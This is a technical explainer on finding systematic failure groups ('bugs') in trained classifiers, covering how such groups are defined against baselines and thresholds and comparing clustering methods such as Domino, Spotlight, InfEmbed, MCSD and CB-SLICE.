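# Grouping a model's errors into bugs and fixing them by fine-tuning

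## What counts as a bug in a trained model

A bug in a trained model is a describable group of inputs on which the model fails much more often than on some stated comparison set. A common example is a vision system that finds nearly every stop sign in its test photographs but misses most of those covered in snow. Because the missed signs have a common feature, an engineer can name the problem, look for more cases and try to correct it with further training. The term comes from ordinary software, where a bug is a fault in the code that a programmer can find and rewrite. A trained model has no faulty line to rewrite, so people have to decide which patterns of mistakes count as bugs.

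### Classifiers, test sets and embeddings

Much of the work on such bugs began with image classifiers. A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels that people have given to a set of examples. Developers then test the model on a test set, which contains labelled examples they kept out of training. The accuracy is the share of answers that match the labels, and the failure rate is the share that do not. The best-known image collection is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, including crayfish and broom. Researchers commonly use its 50,000 validation images as a test set.

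An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, such that similar inputs have embeddings that are close together. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, embeds images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a snowy stop sign is close to the words "a stop sign in the snow". People can use CLIP to search a large set of unlabelled photographs by typing a description, or to look for words that are close to a cluster of photographs. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a small, chosen set of examples, and it is an obvious repair to try once somebody has found a bug.

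### How a good average hides a bad group

A model's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each group, weighted by group size. If the model fails on every example in a group that makes up 1% of the test set, this lowers accuracy by only one point, and nobody would notice it from an overall figure like "94% accurate".

Medicine supplies the most alarming cases. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, recount what happened with models for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, and the models came to rely on the drain. They then often went wrong on patients without one, and a missed collapsed lung in such a patient could be fatal. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, point to skin-lesion classifiers that do worse on melanoma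 and on darker skin. The same thing happens with text: Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is poor at recognising toxic comments about one demographic group. ("Slice" is the research literature's usual word for a group of inputs that share some property.)

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), volunteers tested Google's commercial object detector and found that it missed stop signs and bicycles when snow partly hid them. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) explains why it helps to describe such a failure in words, using the example of a company about to put a detector into self-driving cars. If the company knows that snow causes the errors, it can gather more photographs in snowy regions or delay the launch there. If snow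 is not the cause, that effort is wasted and may even make the model worse on other groups.

### The definition

Two papers from 2022 put the idea as an inequality. One is by Gao and colleagues, and the other is by Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. Stripped of notation that differs between them, it reads:

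$$\mathbb{E}[\text{failure} \mid \text{description}] \; > \; \mathbb{E}[\text{failure} \mid \text{baseline}]$$

A failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, so each expected value is a failure rate. The left side is the failure rate on inputs that fit the description, and the right side is the failure rate on the comparison set, or baseline. Wiles and colleagues compare images of one class that fit a caption with images of that class in general. Gao and colleagues use images in general as the baseline, and they write "≫" (much greater than) without specifying how much greater.

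The left side covers every input that fits the description, including inputs the model gets right and inputs nobody has collected yet. Without that condition, the definition would be worthless, because anyone could group all of a model's errors together and report a failure rate of 100%. This matters in practice because some methods use only errors. *CB-SLICE*, for example, sorts misclassified images into clusters. If a cluster contains forty missed stop signs in snow, someone still has to count the snowy stop signs the model found to calculate an informative failure rate.

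### A worked case

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test set of 1,000 images. Forty of the images show snowy stop signs, and the model misses 24 of them.

The failure rate of the group is 24 out of 40, or 60%. The overall failure rate is 10%, so snowy stop signs fail six times as often as images in general. This ratio is the enrichment. The group also accounts for 24 of the 100 errors, which makes its coverage 24%. Enrichment and coverage are linked by the size of the group:

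$$\text{coverage} = \text{enrichment} \times \text{the group's share of the test set} = 6 \times 4\% = 24\%$$

They are still different quantities, and it is easy to quote the wrong one. Two more invented groups from the same test set show this.

| Group | Images | Errors | Failure rate | Enrichment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy stop signs | 40 | 24 | 60% | 6 | 24% |
| Photographs taken at night | 400 | 60 | 15% | 1.5 | 60% |
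| Stop signs with stickers on them | 3 | 3 | 100% | 10 | 3% |

The night photographs contain most of the errors, but the model classifies 85% of them correctly, so knowing that a photograph was taken at night does little to predict an error. The stickers have the highest failure rate but the least evidence behind it. Even the failure rate for snowy stop signs, 24 out of 40, comes from a modest sample, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. Fixing all the errors on snowy stop signs would raise overall accuracy only from 90% to 92.4%, but it would matter more to people driving in winter than that gain suggests.

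### What a bug is not

A model has a bug when it fails on multiple images that fit the same description. A single error may be the first sign of a bug, but it isn't enough to establish one, because any missed stop sign has a description that fits only that image ("tilted, behind a red van, with a pigeon on top").

Wrong labels are a bigger problem. If a test image is mislabelled, a model that classifies it correctly is marked wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used those new annotations to show that wrong labels are far more common among models' errors than in the test set as a whole. By Guo's count, 11.1% of all the labels are wrong, compared with 28% among the images that one standard classifier misses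 and 61% among the images that 66 classifiers all miss. Someone who looks for bugs among the hardest failures will therefore mostly find labelling mistakes.

An earlier expert review of one strong model had a similar result. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, checked 676 apparent ImageNet mistakes by hand and concluded that 298 of them (44%) were not clear mistakes. In one, the label was "bee" and the model correctly answered "fly", since the insect was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. A test set with many such pictures would appear to reveal a bug about bee-flies, but the fault would be entirely in the labels. The model did have real faults, though, and a person would find about 40% of the mistakes that the review confirmed obviously wrong. Bad labels in the *training* data can cause a genuine bug, because they can teach a model to fail on a group.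 Eyuboglu and colleagues list them among the common causes, along with rare groups and misleading correlations such as the chest drain.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, typically by tiny changes to the pixels, so that a network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The alteration is computed to defeat a model and usually can't be described in a way that would let a person photograph more examples. ImageNet-A is a well-known set of "natural adversarial examples", but its pictures are unaltered photographs that a classifier got wrong, so they don't fit this definition, and some may well belong to bugs.

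Models also get worse when the data change in a general way. The large classifier that Gao and colleagues tested was right on 88.4% of ImageNet but only 81.0% of ImageNet V2, which other researchers collected later by the same procedure. This drop is a general shift rather than a bug, because knowing that an image comes from the second collection doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. The same model scored 64.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and whether that drop counts as a bug depends on the comparison set. Compared with photographs, drawings are a bug, because they are a group that can be described and the model does worse on them. If the comparison set is itself made of drawings, a bug has to be a group of drawings on which the model does worse than on the rest.

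### Choosing the baseline and the threshold

The inequality doesn't specify which inputs to compare with or how large the difference must be, and researchers have chosen differently on both. To see how much the baseline matters, suppose that the invented test set also contains 60 stop signs without snow, and that the model misses 3 of them. It still fails on 60% of snowy stop signs, but their enrichment depends on which inputs they are compared with. Each of the comparisons below has a precedent. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) apply the last one to chest X-rays in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, comparing images that share a diagnosis but differ in whether they have some attribute, such as a side-on view.

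| Comparison set | Failures in it | Enrichment of snowy stop signs | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 6 | Gao and colleagues |
| All images outside the group | 76 of 960 (7.9%) | 7.6 | Eyuboglu and colleagues |
| All stop signs | 27 of 100 (27%) | 2.2 | Wiles and colleagues; Johnson and colleagues |
| Stop signs without snow | 3 of 60 (5%) | 12 | Liu and colleagues |

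Thresholds vary just as much. Johnson and colleagues count a group as failing if accuracy on it is at least 20 percentage points lower than on its class, though they also tried other cut-offs. Eyuboglu and colleagues call the margin "application-dependent" and set it at 10 points in their experiments. Liu and colleagues also require 10. In the user study by Gao and colleagues, a topic counted as a bug once a volunteer had found 8 or 10 failures in it, depending on the task. This rule is convenient for a timed exercise, but a count of failures doesn't include how many images passed.

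*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single error-rate threshold suits every pattern, because error rates differ so much between patterns, and that a high rate may only reflect sloppy grouping. It instead scores how strongly each input fits the pattern's description and checks whether errors become more likely as the score rises. This suits properties that come in degrees, like the amount of snow on a sign. The test still requires someone to choose a threshold, in this case a minimum slope, which the paper sets at 0.2.

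The threshold for a bug can be set on the ratio of a group's failure rate to the baseline rate, or on the gap between them. When the baseline is low, the ratio can be large even if the gap is small. A rise from 1% to 5% is fivefold but only four percentage points. When the baseline is high, the ratio has to be small, because a group can't fail more than 100% of the time. With a baseline of 60%, it can't exceed about 1.7. The choice between ratio and gap matters in two published cases.

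### Two hard cases

The crayfish case comes from Wiles and colleagues, who tested a classifier on pictures from an image generator. It failed on 0.93% of crayfish in general and on 6.31% of crayfish in a net. These are fairly serious failures, because they were counted under a lenient rule based on the classifier's top three guesses. The second rate is almost seven times the first, which would pass most ratio tests. But the gap is 5.4 points, far below the 20 that Johnson and colleagues ask for and also below the 10 used in *Domino*.

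In ten repeated runs, the classifier mistook generated pictures of crayfish in nets for a chainlink fence significantly more often than generated pictures of crayfish in general (p < 0.0001), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference is small, though. The same classifier fails on 18% of ImageNet's own photographs of crayfish, a higher rate than on the generated pictures with nets. Wiles and colleagues suspect that the generator produces unusually typical pictures, which seems right. The 18% is therefore the wrong baseline for judging the net, because the source of the pictures differs too. Among generated pictures, the net does cause errors, and this looks like a real bug of modest size. Whether to spend money on fixing it depends on how often nets appear where the model is used.

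The broom case is less clear, because whether its failure rate is high depends on the baseline. An automatic method had proposed the description "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", and when Gao and colleagues checked it on fresh photographs, a large classifier failed on about 10% of them. They consider that rate low and take it as a sign that the description missed whatever makes the model fail. The rate is more than seven times the 1.33% average for generic photographs they retrieved for six categories, including broom. But it is below the 11.47% average on ImageNet's validation images, so by that comparison the description doesn't identify a bug.

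Much of the difference between those two baselines probably comes from the scoring. Gao and colleagues counted a failure only if the model named an object that was absent from the picture. ImageNet scoring accepts only one label per picture, so a model that answers "chair" for a picture labelled "broom" would be marked wrong even if the picture shows both. According to Volkov and colleagues, a third of the validation images need more than one label, and wrong labels raise the apparent failure rate further. The 1.33% is therefore the fairer comparison, though it is an average over six categories and a poor substitute for a figure on brooms alone. Because that baseline is so rough and the gap is under nine points, the broom group could reasonably be counted as a bug or not.

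A failure rate alone does not show whether a group is a bug. Calling a group a bug also requires stating the baseline, the threshold, and the rule for counting a failure. The best baseline for measuring what the group's description adds is the failure rate on inputs of the same class, from the same source, scored by the same rule.

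## Grouping errors by clustering

A test set may reveal hundreds of errors, and sorting them into groups by eye, to then check whether each group is a bug, is slow. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) used a standard image classifier to pick out cars among ImageNet's validation images, then displayed all 155 of its mistakes together. Even with so few, they found it hard to see trends, and several of the "mistakes" were cars that weren't labeled as cars in ImageNet.

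A slice discovery method is an algorithm that automates the sorting. It takes a model and labelled data and returns groups of examples on which the model does badly. The data has to come from outside the training set, because a large network fits its training data so closely that it makes few errors there. Most of these methods represent each example as an embedding, cluster the embeddings in a way that takes the model's errors into account, and rank the clusters by failure rate or a similar measure. A person then looks through the top few clusters and tries to work out what the examples in each have in common.

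### Why ordinary clustering returns topics

The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its examples, and repeats until little changes. Applied to CLIP embeddings of street photographs, it would probably produce clusters of buses, junctions at night and snowy roads, because these are the largest differences among the pictures. K-means doesn't use the tested model's answers, so two models with completely different bugs would get identical clusters. Suppose the 40 snowy stop signs from the invented test set fall in a cluster of 200 snowy streets, and the model gets 24 of the signs wrong but makes no other errors in the cluster. The cluster's failure rate is then 24 out of 200, or 12%, only slightly above the overall 10%.

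d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, measured this effect on four models, which classified faces, classified ImageNet pictures, judged product reviews and predicted film ratings. They fitted ordinary clusters to each model's data and compared them with regions that an algorithm had picked for their high average loss. (Loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is, and it is largest for confident mistakes.) For three of the models, no ordinary cluster had an average loss as high as that of the first region the search found. For the review model two clusters did, but they contained fewer examples. Ordinary clustering tended to split a high-loss region across several clusters, so that none of them looked especially bad.

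Sorting by loss alone fails for a different reason. The examples with the highest loss tend to have little in common except a strange label. d'Eon and colleagues found that almost all of the product reviews with the highest loss had the wrong label. One review called a CD a waste of money but had a rating of four or five stars. One of the ImageNet pictures with the highest loss shows a squirrel holding a piece of pizza and is labeled "pizza".

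A method therefore has to use both similarity and error. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the obvious approach, adding the loss to the embedding as one more number and running an ordinary clustering algorithm, often misses the failing groups. This is probably because the embedding's hundreds of other numbers outweigh the loss.

### How Domino works

Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed Domino instead, and researchers were still comparing new methods with it in 2026. Domino first embeds each example with CLIP or a similar model trained on pairs of inputs and text. CLIP suits everyday photographs but represents X-rays poorly, so for chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained embeddings on the X-rays and recordings paired with their doctors' reports. If an embedding is very long, Domino compresses it to 128 numbers.

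The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as if they came from a fixed number of hidden groups (25 in the experiments). Each group has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of answers from the tested model. Fitting means choosing the groups so that the following quantity is as large as possible:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{\bar{k}} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

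Here $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ is its label and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer. $P(S_j)$ is the share of the data that belongs to group $j$. $P(z_i \mid S_j)$ is a bell-shaped distribution around the group's centre, with a separate width for each coordinate. The last two factors are frequencies, such as "95% of this group has the label *stop sign*" and "the model answers *stop sign* for 5% of it". The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much labels and answers count relative to the embedding.

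To fit the groups, the algorithm alternates between calculating how probable it is that each example belongs to each group and recomputing each group's centre, widths and frequencies from its probable members. Eyuboglu and colleagues first started from k-means clusters, but got groups that mixed errors with correct answers. They therefore start each group with examples that nearly all have the same combination of true label and model answer, such as stop signs that the model called something else.

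Many of the fitted groups contain mostly correct answers, and Domino has to discard them. For each group, it compares each class's share of the labels with its share of the model's answers, adds up the differences, and keeps the groups with the largest totals. In a group of missed stop signs, the total is large because all the labels are "stop sign" and most of the answers aren't. The rule would miss a group of ten cats that the model called dogs and ten dogs that it called cats, because the shares would be identical. Such groups should be rare, since the mixture model tends to separate the two kinds of error. Finally, Domino captions each remaining group.

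### The weight on errors

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of $\gamma$. Suppose the model has missed a stop sign that could join either of two groups in the mixture. The model misses 5% of the signs in group A and 95% of those in group B, so the miss favours group B by 19 to 1. But the embedding has 128 coordinates, and the formula multiplies their probabilities together. If each coordinate favours group A by just 26%, the product favours A by about seven trillion to one, and the missed sign joins the group of signs that the model mostly finds. With $\gamma = 10$, the factor of 19 becomes $19^{10}$, or about six trillion, which nearly balances the factor from the embedding.

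If the weight is too low, the embedding determines the groups, and Domino returns coherent groups on which the model does well. If it is too high, the embedding has little effect, and Domino groups errors almost entirely by type, putting all the missed stop signs together whether snow, stickers or darkness caused the miss. Eyuboglu and colleagues used a weight of 10 in their experiments and 40 in the walk-through with the car detector. They advise users to lower the weight when the groups look incoherent and raise it when the model does well on them. The right value can't be computed from the data, so the result depends partly on the judgement of whoever is looking at the groups.

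With that setting, Domino's groups for the car detector included car interiors, cars driving off-road, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. Another group had no visible theme. The group of car interiors contained only 15 images, and in most of them the model had missed the car or recognised it with low confidence. This may point to a bug worth investigating, but 15 images are very little evidence. The list of groups alone also doesn't show which other bugs Domino failed to find.

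### Testing on planted groups

To estimate how often a method misses a bug, researchers need models whose bugs they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues made such models by altering the training data in one of three ways. They made a subclass rare, so that it was only 1% to 10% of its class. Or they created a correlation between the label and another property, like the one between collapsed lungs and chest drains. Or they put wrong labels on 1% to 30% of a subclass. They trained a network on the altered data and kept the case if accuracy on the affected group was at least 10 points lower than elsewhere.

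In their walk-through, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a model to detect neckties in photographs of celebrities, selecting the training pictures so that people in glasses usually wore neckties. The model wrongly reported a tie on about half of the tieless people with glasses, compared with under 1% of tieless people overall. Domino had no access to the annotations about glasses, but the ten most typical members of one of its groups were all tieless people in glasses.

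The full benchmark has 1,235 such settings, of which 984 use everyday photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use brain recordings. Each planted group was large enough to lower the model's accuracy by 10 points, but Domino recovered the group in only 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

The detailed results qualify the two explanations that the benchmark seems to support. The first is that CLIP embeddings help because they incorporate meaning from text. On photographs, CLIP beat an image-only embedding by 9 points when Eyuboglu and colleagues simulated the tested model's answers, but the two did equally well with actual trained networks. The second explanation is the mixture model, which scored about twice as well as the next-best clustering method on photographs with rare or wrongly labelled groups. On correlation settings, however, simply sorting the examples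 by true label and model answer worked better than Domino. If a tie detector's false alarms are nearly all people in glasses, for example, sorting out the false alarms already gives the planted group. Correlation settings make up 706 of the 1,235 settings, so more than half of the benchmark tests a kind of bug that people may not need clustering to find.

Planted groups are still the only practical way to count misses, and they let researchers compare methods on identical data. But a trained model may have other bugs, and a method that finds one of those gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated models that make random errors everywhere outside the planted group, and scores were often higher on these, as one would expect. The scoring is also lenient. For each returned group, it computes the share of the ten most typical members that belong to the planted group, then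 keeps only the highest share. A user looking at ten returned groups doesn't know which one matches best, and the score doesn't fall if the other nine are worthless.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, built a test that can also count false groups. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained networks to report whether a square was present. They gave each network wrong training labels for one, two or three kinds of picture, so its accuracy was nearly zero on those kinds and about 99% on the rest. Because a few properties define every picture, they knew the complete list of bugs. All the methods they tested did worse as the number of bugs rose, often because they merged two bugs into one group. Earlier benchmarks mostly planted one bug per model, so their scores probably overstate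 how well the methods work on real models with several bugs.

Scores don't carry over from one kind of data to another. Domino found 64% of the planted bugs in the pictures of shapes. When Plumb and colleagues planted bugs in photographs, such as failing on elephants with people, Domino found only 38%, even with a looser criterion for success. They excluded 25 of the 90 photographic cases because the network hadn't learned all the bugs they tried to plant. It is also unclear whether bugs created by deliberately wrong labels resemble those that arise naturally. People can plant a bug only where somebody has already annotated the relevant property, whereas slice discovery methods are meant to find properties that nobody thought to annotate.

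### Similar to whom?

Domino relies on CLIP to decide which pictures resemble each other. Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, instead uses the tested model's own final hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the model computes its answer. Spotlight looks for a single compact region of that space with a high average loss. Example $i$ gets a weight that falls with its distance from the region's centre $\mu$:

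$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's representation of the example, and $\tau$ controls how tight the region is. The algorithm adjusts $\mu$ and $\tau$ to maximise the weighted average loss, subject to a minimum total weight. Without the minimum, the region would shrink around the few examples with the highest loss. d'Eon and colleagues set it at 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data, after finding that smaller regions had no visible theme and larger ones included too much. To find a second region, the algorithm reduces the loss of examples in the first one and searches again.

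On a model that predicted gender from faces, the regions included faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, and black faces in poor light. On the review model, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had been trained only on English. The results for chest X-rays were less convincing. Spotlight picked out very high-contrast images and images with a letter "R" at the side, but both were easy to see in a list of the worst errors.

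PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, also uses the model's own representation but reduces it to two dimensions, since clustering is usually easier in few dimensions. It adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third dimension, fits a mixture model and ranks the groups by failure rate times number of errors. In the invented test set, the scores are 0.60 × 24 = 14.4 for snowy stop signs, 0.15 × 60 = 9 for night photographs and 1.00 × 3 = 3 for signs with stickers. This order seems better than ranking by failure rate or number of errors alone. PlaneSpot found 88% of the planted bugs in the pictures of shapes and 48% in photographs, the highest rates in both tests. But when Plumb and colleagues mapped well-known datasets this way, many documented bugs appeared as small or oddly shaped patches that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return. They suggest letting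 people draw the boundaries instead.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's own representation is a good guide to its bugs. Eyuboglu and colleagues found it nearly 15 points worse than CLIP on photographs. The gap was much smaller in the correlation settings, presumably because a network that relies on chest drains has to represent them. In tests by Plumb and colleagues, Spotlight scored 79% to Domino's 64% on shapes, but only 14% to Domino's 38% on photographs. Based on follow-up experiments, they attribute part of this reversal to CLIP, whose training data look more like photographs than like coloured squares. A model's own representation may leave out the property that matters. If a network ignores snow, for example, a snowy sign and a dirty sign may look alike in its final layer. The drawback of an outside embedding is that it separates pictures by features the tested model may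 never use.

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) order examples along a direction in CLIP's embedding space instead of clustering them in the usual sense. For each class, they train a linear classifier to predict from the embedding whether the tested model gets an example right. The classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates successes from errors, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary runs from easy examples to hard ones. Two examples count as similar if they lie equally far along it. In a test with faces, they trained a model to tell old people from young ones on data in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as errors.

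This approach has an advantage over clustering, which returns clusters whether or not the errors follow a pattern. If the linear classifier can't predict errors on examples it wasn't trained on, that suggests the class has no simple pattern of failure. Jain and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy on such examples rose with the strength of the correlation they had planted. However, each class gets only one direction. If a model misses stop signs in snow and also stop signs behind trees, one direction has to represent both, and the examples it ranks as hardest may be a mixture of the two.

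### Wrong for the same reason

The methods so far compare what examples look like, either to CLIP or to the tested model. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, compare the causes of the model's answers instead. Their method, InfEmbed, puts two test examples together if the same training examples affected them in the same way. It relies on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example $z$ would change if developers removed one training example $z'$ and retrained the model:

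$$I(z', z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the loss on $z$ responds to small changes in each of the model's parameters, and $H$ describes how the average loss curves around the trained model. Fully describing one test example would take an influence value for every training example, so InfEmbed compresses these values into about 100 numbers that approximately preserve the influences. It then runs ordinary k-means on the compressed values to group the test examples.

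It may seem odd that k-means works here when it returns topics elsewhere. Wang and colleagues explain why by working out the case in which only the model's last layer counts. The similarity of two examples is then

$$(y - p)^{\top}(y' - p') \times x^{\top}x'$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the model's representations, $y$ and $y'$ are the true labels as lists of zeros and ones, and $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities that the model gives to each class. The second factor is the kind of similarity that Spotlight uses. The first factor brings in the errors. Take a model that sorts pictures into "stop sign" and "other". If it gives two stop signs only a 10% chance of being stop signs, the first factor is 1.62. If it gives one of them 10% and the other 99%, the factor is 0.018, ninety times smaller. Errors therefore separate from successes without any $\gamma$ to adjust.

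The method can also list the training examples that most harmed the model's predictions on a group. In one ImageNet group, the model often misclassified vine snakes and analogue clocks. The most harmful training images all contained a clock hand, which looks somewhat like a thin snake. Wang and colleagues define a coherent group as one whose errors share a cause of this kind. The group of snakes and clocks meets that definition much more clearly than it fits a description people would understand. The user still has to guess which feature of the training images caused the errors.

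A second example uses short news articles, which a text classifier sorted into four subjects with 93% accuracy. InfEmbed found nine groups, totaling 452 articles, on which the classifier's accuracy was 3%. One group consisted of 45 business stories that the model had all classified as world news, perhaps because they named countries such as Nigeria. Another group had 139 articles, mostly labeled "science/technology", and the model classified most of them as "business". Many of these were about companies like Google and Intel, and the labels may well be wrong.

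These accuracy figures don't measure how often the model fails on any kind of input that can be described. The nine groups contain about 440 of the model's 475 errors and hardly any correct answers, so InfEmbed has mostly grouped errors with other errors. Business stories that name a country went to other groups when the model classified them correctly.

### Closeness along a graph

The methods above are meant to find coherent groups but don't measure coherence directly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) includes coherence in the quantity it maximises. The method assumes that realistic images fill only a manifold, a thin, curved part of the space of possible embeddings. A straight line between two points can cut across the empty space outside the manifold, like a tunnel between two places on a globe, so it is better to measure distance along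 the surface, from one example to its neighbours and on to theirs.

Their method, MCSD, approximates this surface by linking each example to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. A group's compactness is the average number of links each member has to other members. To check that compactness reflects meaning, Yu and colleagues compared broad groups of celebrity photographs with narrower groups inside them, such as blond people with blond men. Compactness always rose as the group became narrower. Variance, which uses straight-line distances, should have fallen, but it sometimes rose.

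MCSD gives every example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w} \; \sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

The first sum rewards high loss $\ell_i$. The second rewards links inside the group, with $q_{ij} = 1$ if example $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of $i$ and 0 otherwise. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, so the trade-off that Domino handles with $\gamma$ remains. The user must also choose $\alpha$, the largest share of the data that the group may take up. The method returns one group, and to get another, the user removes the first group from the data and runs the method again.

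Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on the 886 publicly available settings from Domino's benchmark, all of which use photographs. The table shows their results beside those Wang and colleagues reported for photographs from the same benchmark. Each figure is the share of the ten most typical members of a returned group that belong to the planted group.

| Planted group | Domino (2023 test) | InfEmbed (2023 test) | Domino (2026 test) | MCSD (2026 test) |
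|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 40% | 65% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Correlation | 45% | 55% | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Wrong labels | 60% | 67% | 51.7% | 60.6% |

Both new methods beat Domino on every row, usually by around 10 points. We can't tell from these results whether InfEmbed beats MCSD. Neither paper compared them directly, and Domino's scores differ by up to 12.5 points between the two tests, so the set of cases or the settings must have differed. On the pictures of shapes, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted bugs, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but 15% of its groups were false, about twice PlaneSpot's rate.

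The rankings vary considerably with the benchmark. PlaneSpot came first in the paper that introduced it, but last of four methods in tests by Yu and colleagues, where it scored between 18% and 29%. So far each new method has come first in its own paper, which is a reason to discount small leads. MCSD also scores best on compactness, but this means little because the method maximises compactness.

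MCSD's results on ordinary data are easier to interpret. A blond-hair classifier correctly labeled 76.4% of blond people but only 33.8% of MCSD's group, and the sampled pictures from that group all showed men. Accuracy was about the same on Domino's group, but that group mixed men and women. MCSD needs only the loss on each example, so it also works for tasks without a fixed list of labels. Applied to a detector for driving scenes, it showed that pedestrians and traffic lights were both harder to detect at night. A toxic-comment classifier correctly labeled 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in MCSD's group. Most comments in that group were positive about minorities, which seems to have led the model to classify them as harmless.

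### Clustering by mistaken concepts

CB-SLICE (Konforti et al., May 2026) groups errors by what the model got wrong on the way to its answer. It requires a concept bottleneck model, a network that first estimates whether each concept on a list is present, such as "medium size" or "lake background" for a photograph of a bird. The network then computes the class from those estimates alone. If the class is wrong, either the estimates are wrong or the network combined them incorrectly.

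The method begins with the misclassified images and finds the concepts that matter most to the errors. For each image and each concept, it sets the concept to absent and then to present, and measures how far the predicted class probabilities move:

$$T_i = (1 - \hat{c}_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i = 0} \,\|\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i = 1} \,\|\, \hat{y})$$

$\hat{c}_i$ is the network's estimate of the probability that concept $i$ is present, $\hat{y}$ is its original prediction, and $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the largest average effect in each class and fits a mixture model to the network's scores for them. Two extra terms favour groups whose members have the same true concepts and the same estimated concepts. Domino treats labels and answers in the same way, one stage after the concepts.

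Konforti and colleagues ran the comparison on four datasets, each with two known failing groups. The failing groups are land birds over water and water birds over land in Waterbirds, blond men and women in heavy make-up in CelebA, and cats outdoors and dogs indoors in MetaShift. In MNIST-Sum, the network adds two handwritten digits and fails on certain pairs. The table gives the same ten-member score as before, for networks that learned the concepts and the classes together.

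| Dataset | k-means | Spotlight | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 9% | 0% | 62% | 83% |
| CelebA | 12% | 10% | 64% | 84% |
| MetaShift | 15% | 13% | 86% | 91% |
| MNIST-Sum | 8% | 5% | 41% | 100% |

Clustering does badly when it ignores errors, as the k-means column shows. Spotlight does no better, and Konforti and colleagues suggest that high loss alone doesn't separate one kind of failure from another. The size of CB-SLICE's lead depends on how the network is trained. When the network learns the concepts first and the classes afterwards, the lead over Domino grows on CelebA (92% against 63%) but shrinks on Waterbirds (78% against 72%), and on MetaShift an older clustering method called GEORGE does as well as CB-SLICE. Four datasets with eight known groups are a much narrower test than 886 settings. Part of the lead probably comes from clustering only errors, as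 Konforti and colleagues themselves point out.

In one of the groups CB-SLICE found in Waterbirds, the network misclassified land birds as water birds after wrongly estimating that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds, so this estimate pushed the network towards the wrong answer. Reliance on the background, the standard explanation for errors on Waterbirds, can't fully explain these mistakes, because the network classified about 80% of land birds over water correctly. In other CB-SLICE groups, the network got all the key concepts right and still chose the wrong class. This usually happened with combinations of concepts that were rare in training, such as blond men without a big nose, which suggests a different repair, collecting more examples of those combinations.

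CB-SLICE depends on having the right concepts. If none of them covers snow, for example, it can't attribute an error to snow. Waterbirds came with annotations for 112 concepts, mostly parts of birds, but few real datasets have such annotations. CB-SLICE also analyses a concept bottleneck model, which may have different bugs from the ordinary classifier a company already uses. Before acting on a group, the company would have to measure how often its own classifier fails on the same kind of input.

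## Describing a group of errors in words

A slice discovery method might return forty missed stop signs as a list of file names. The list is of little use until somebody notices that snow partly covers all the signs. With that description, an engineer can look for more examples, count how many the model misses and decide what to do. Describing a group can be harder than finding it, as it was for the vine snakes and analogue clocks that InfEmbed grouped together.

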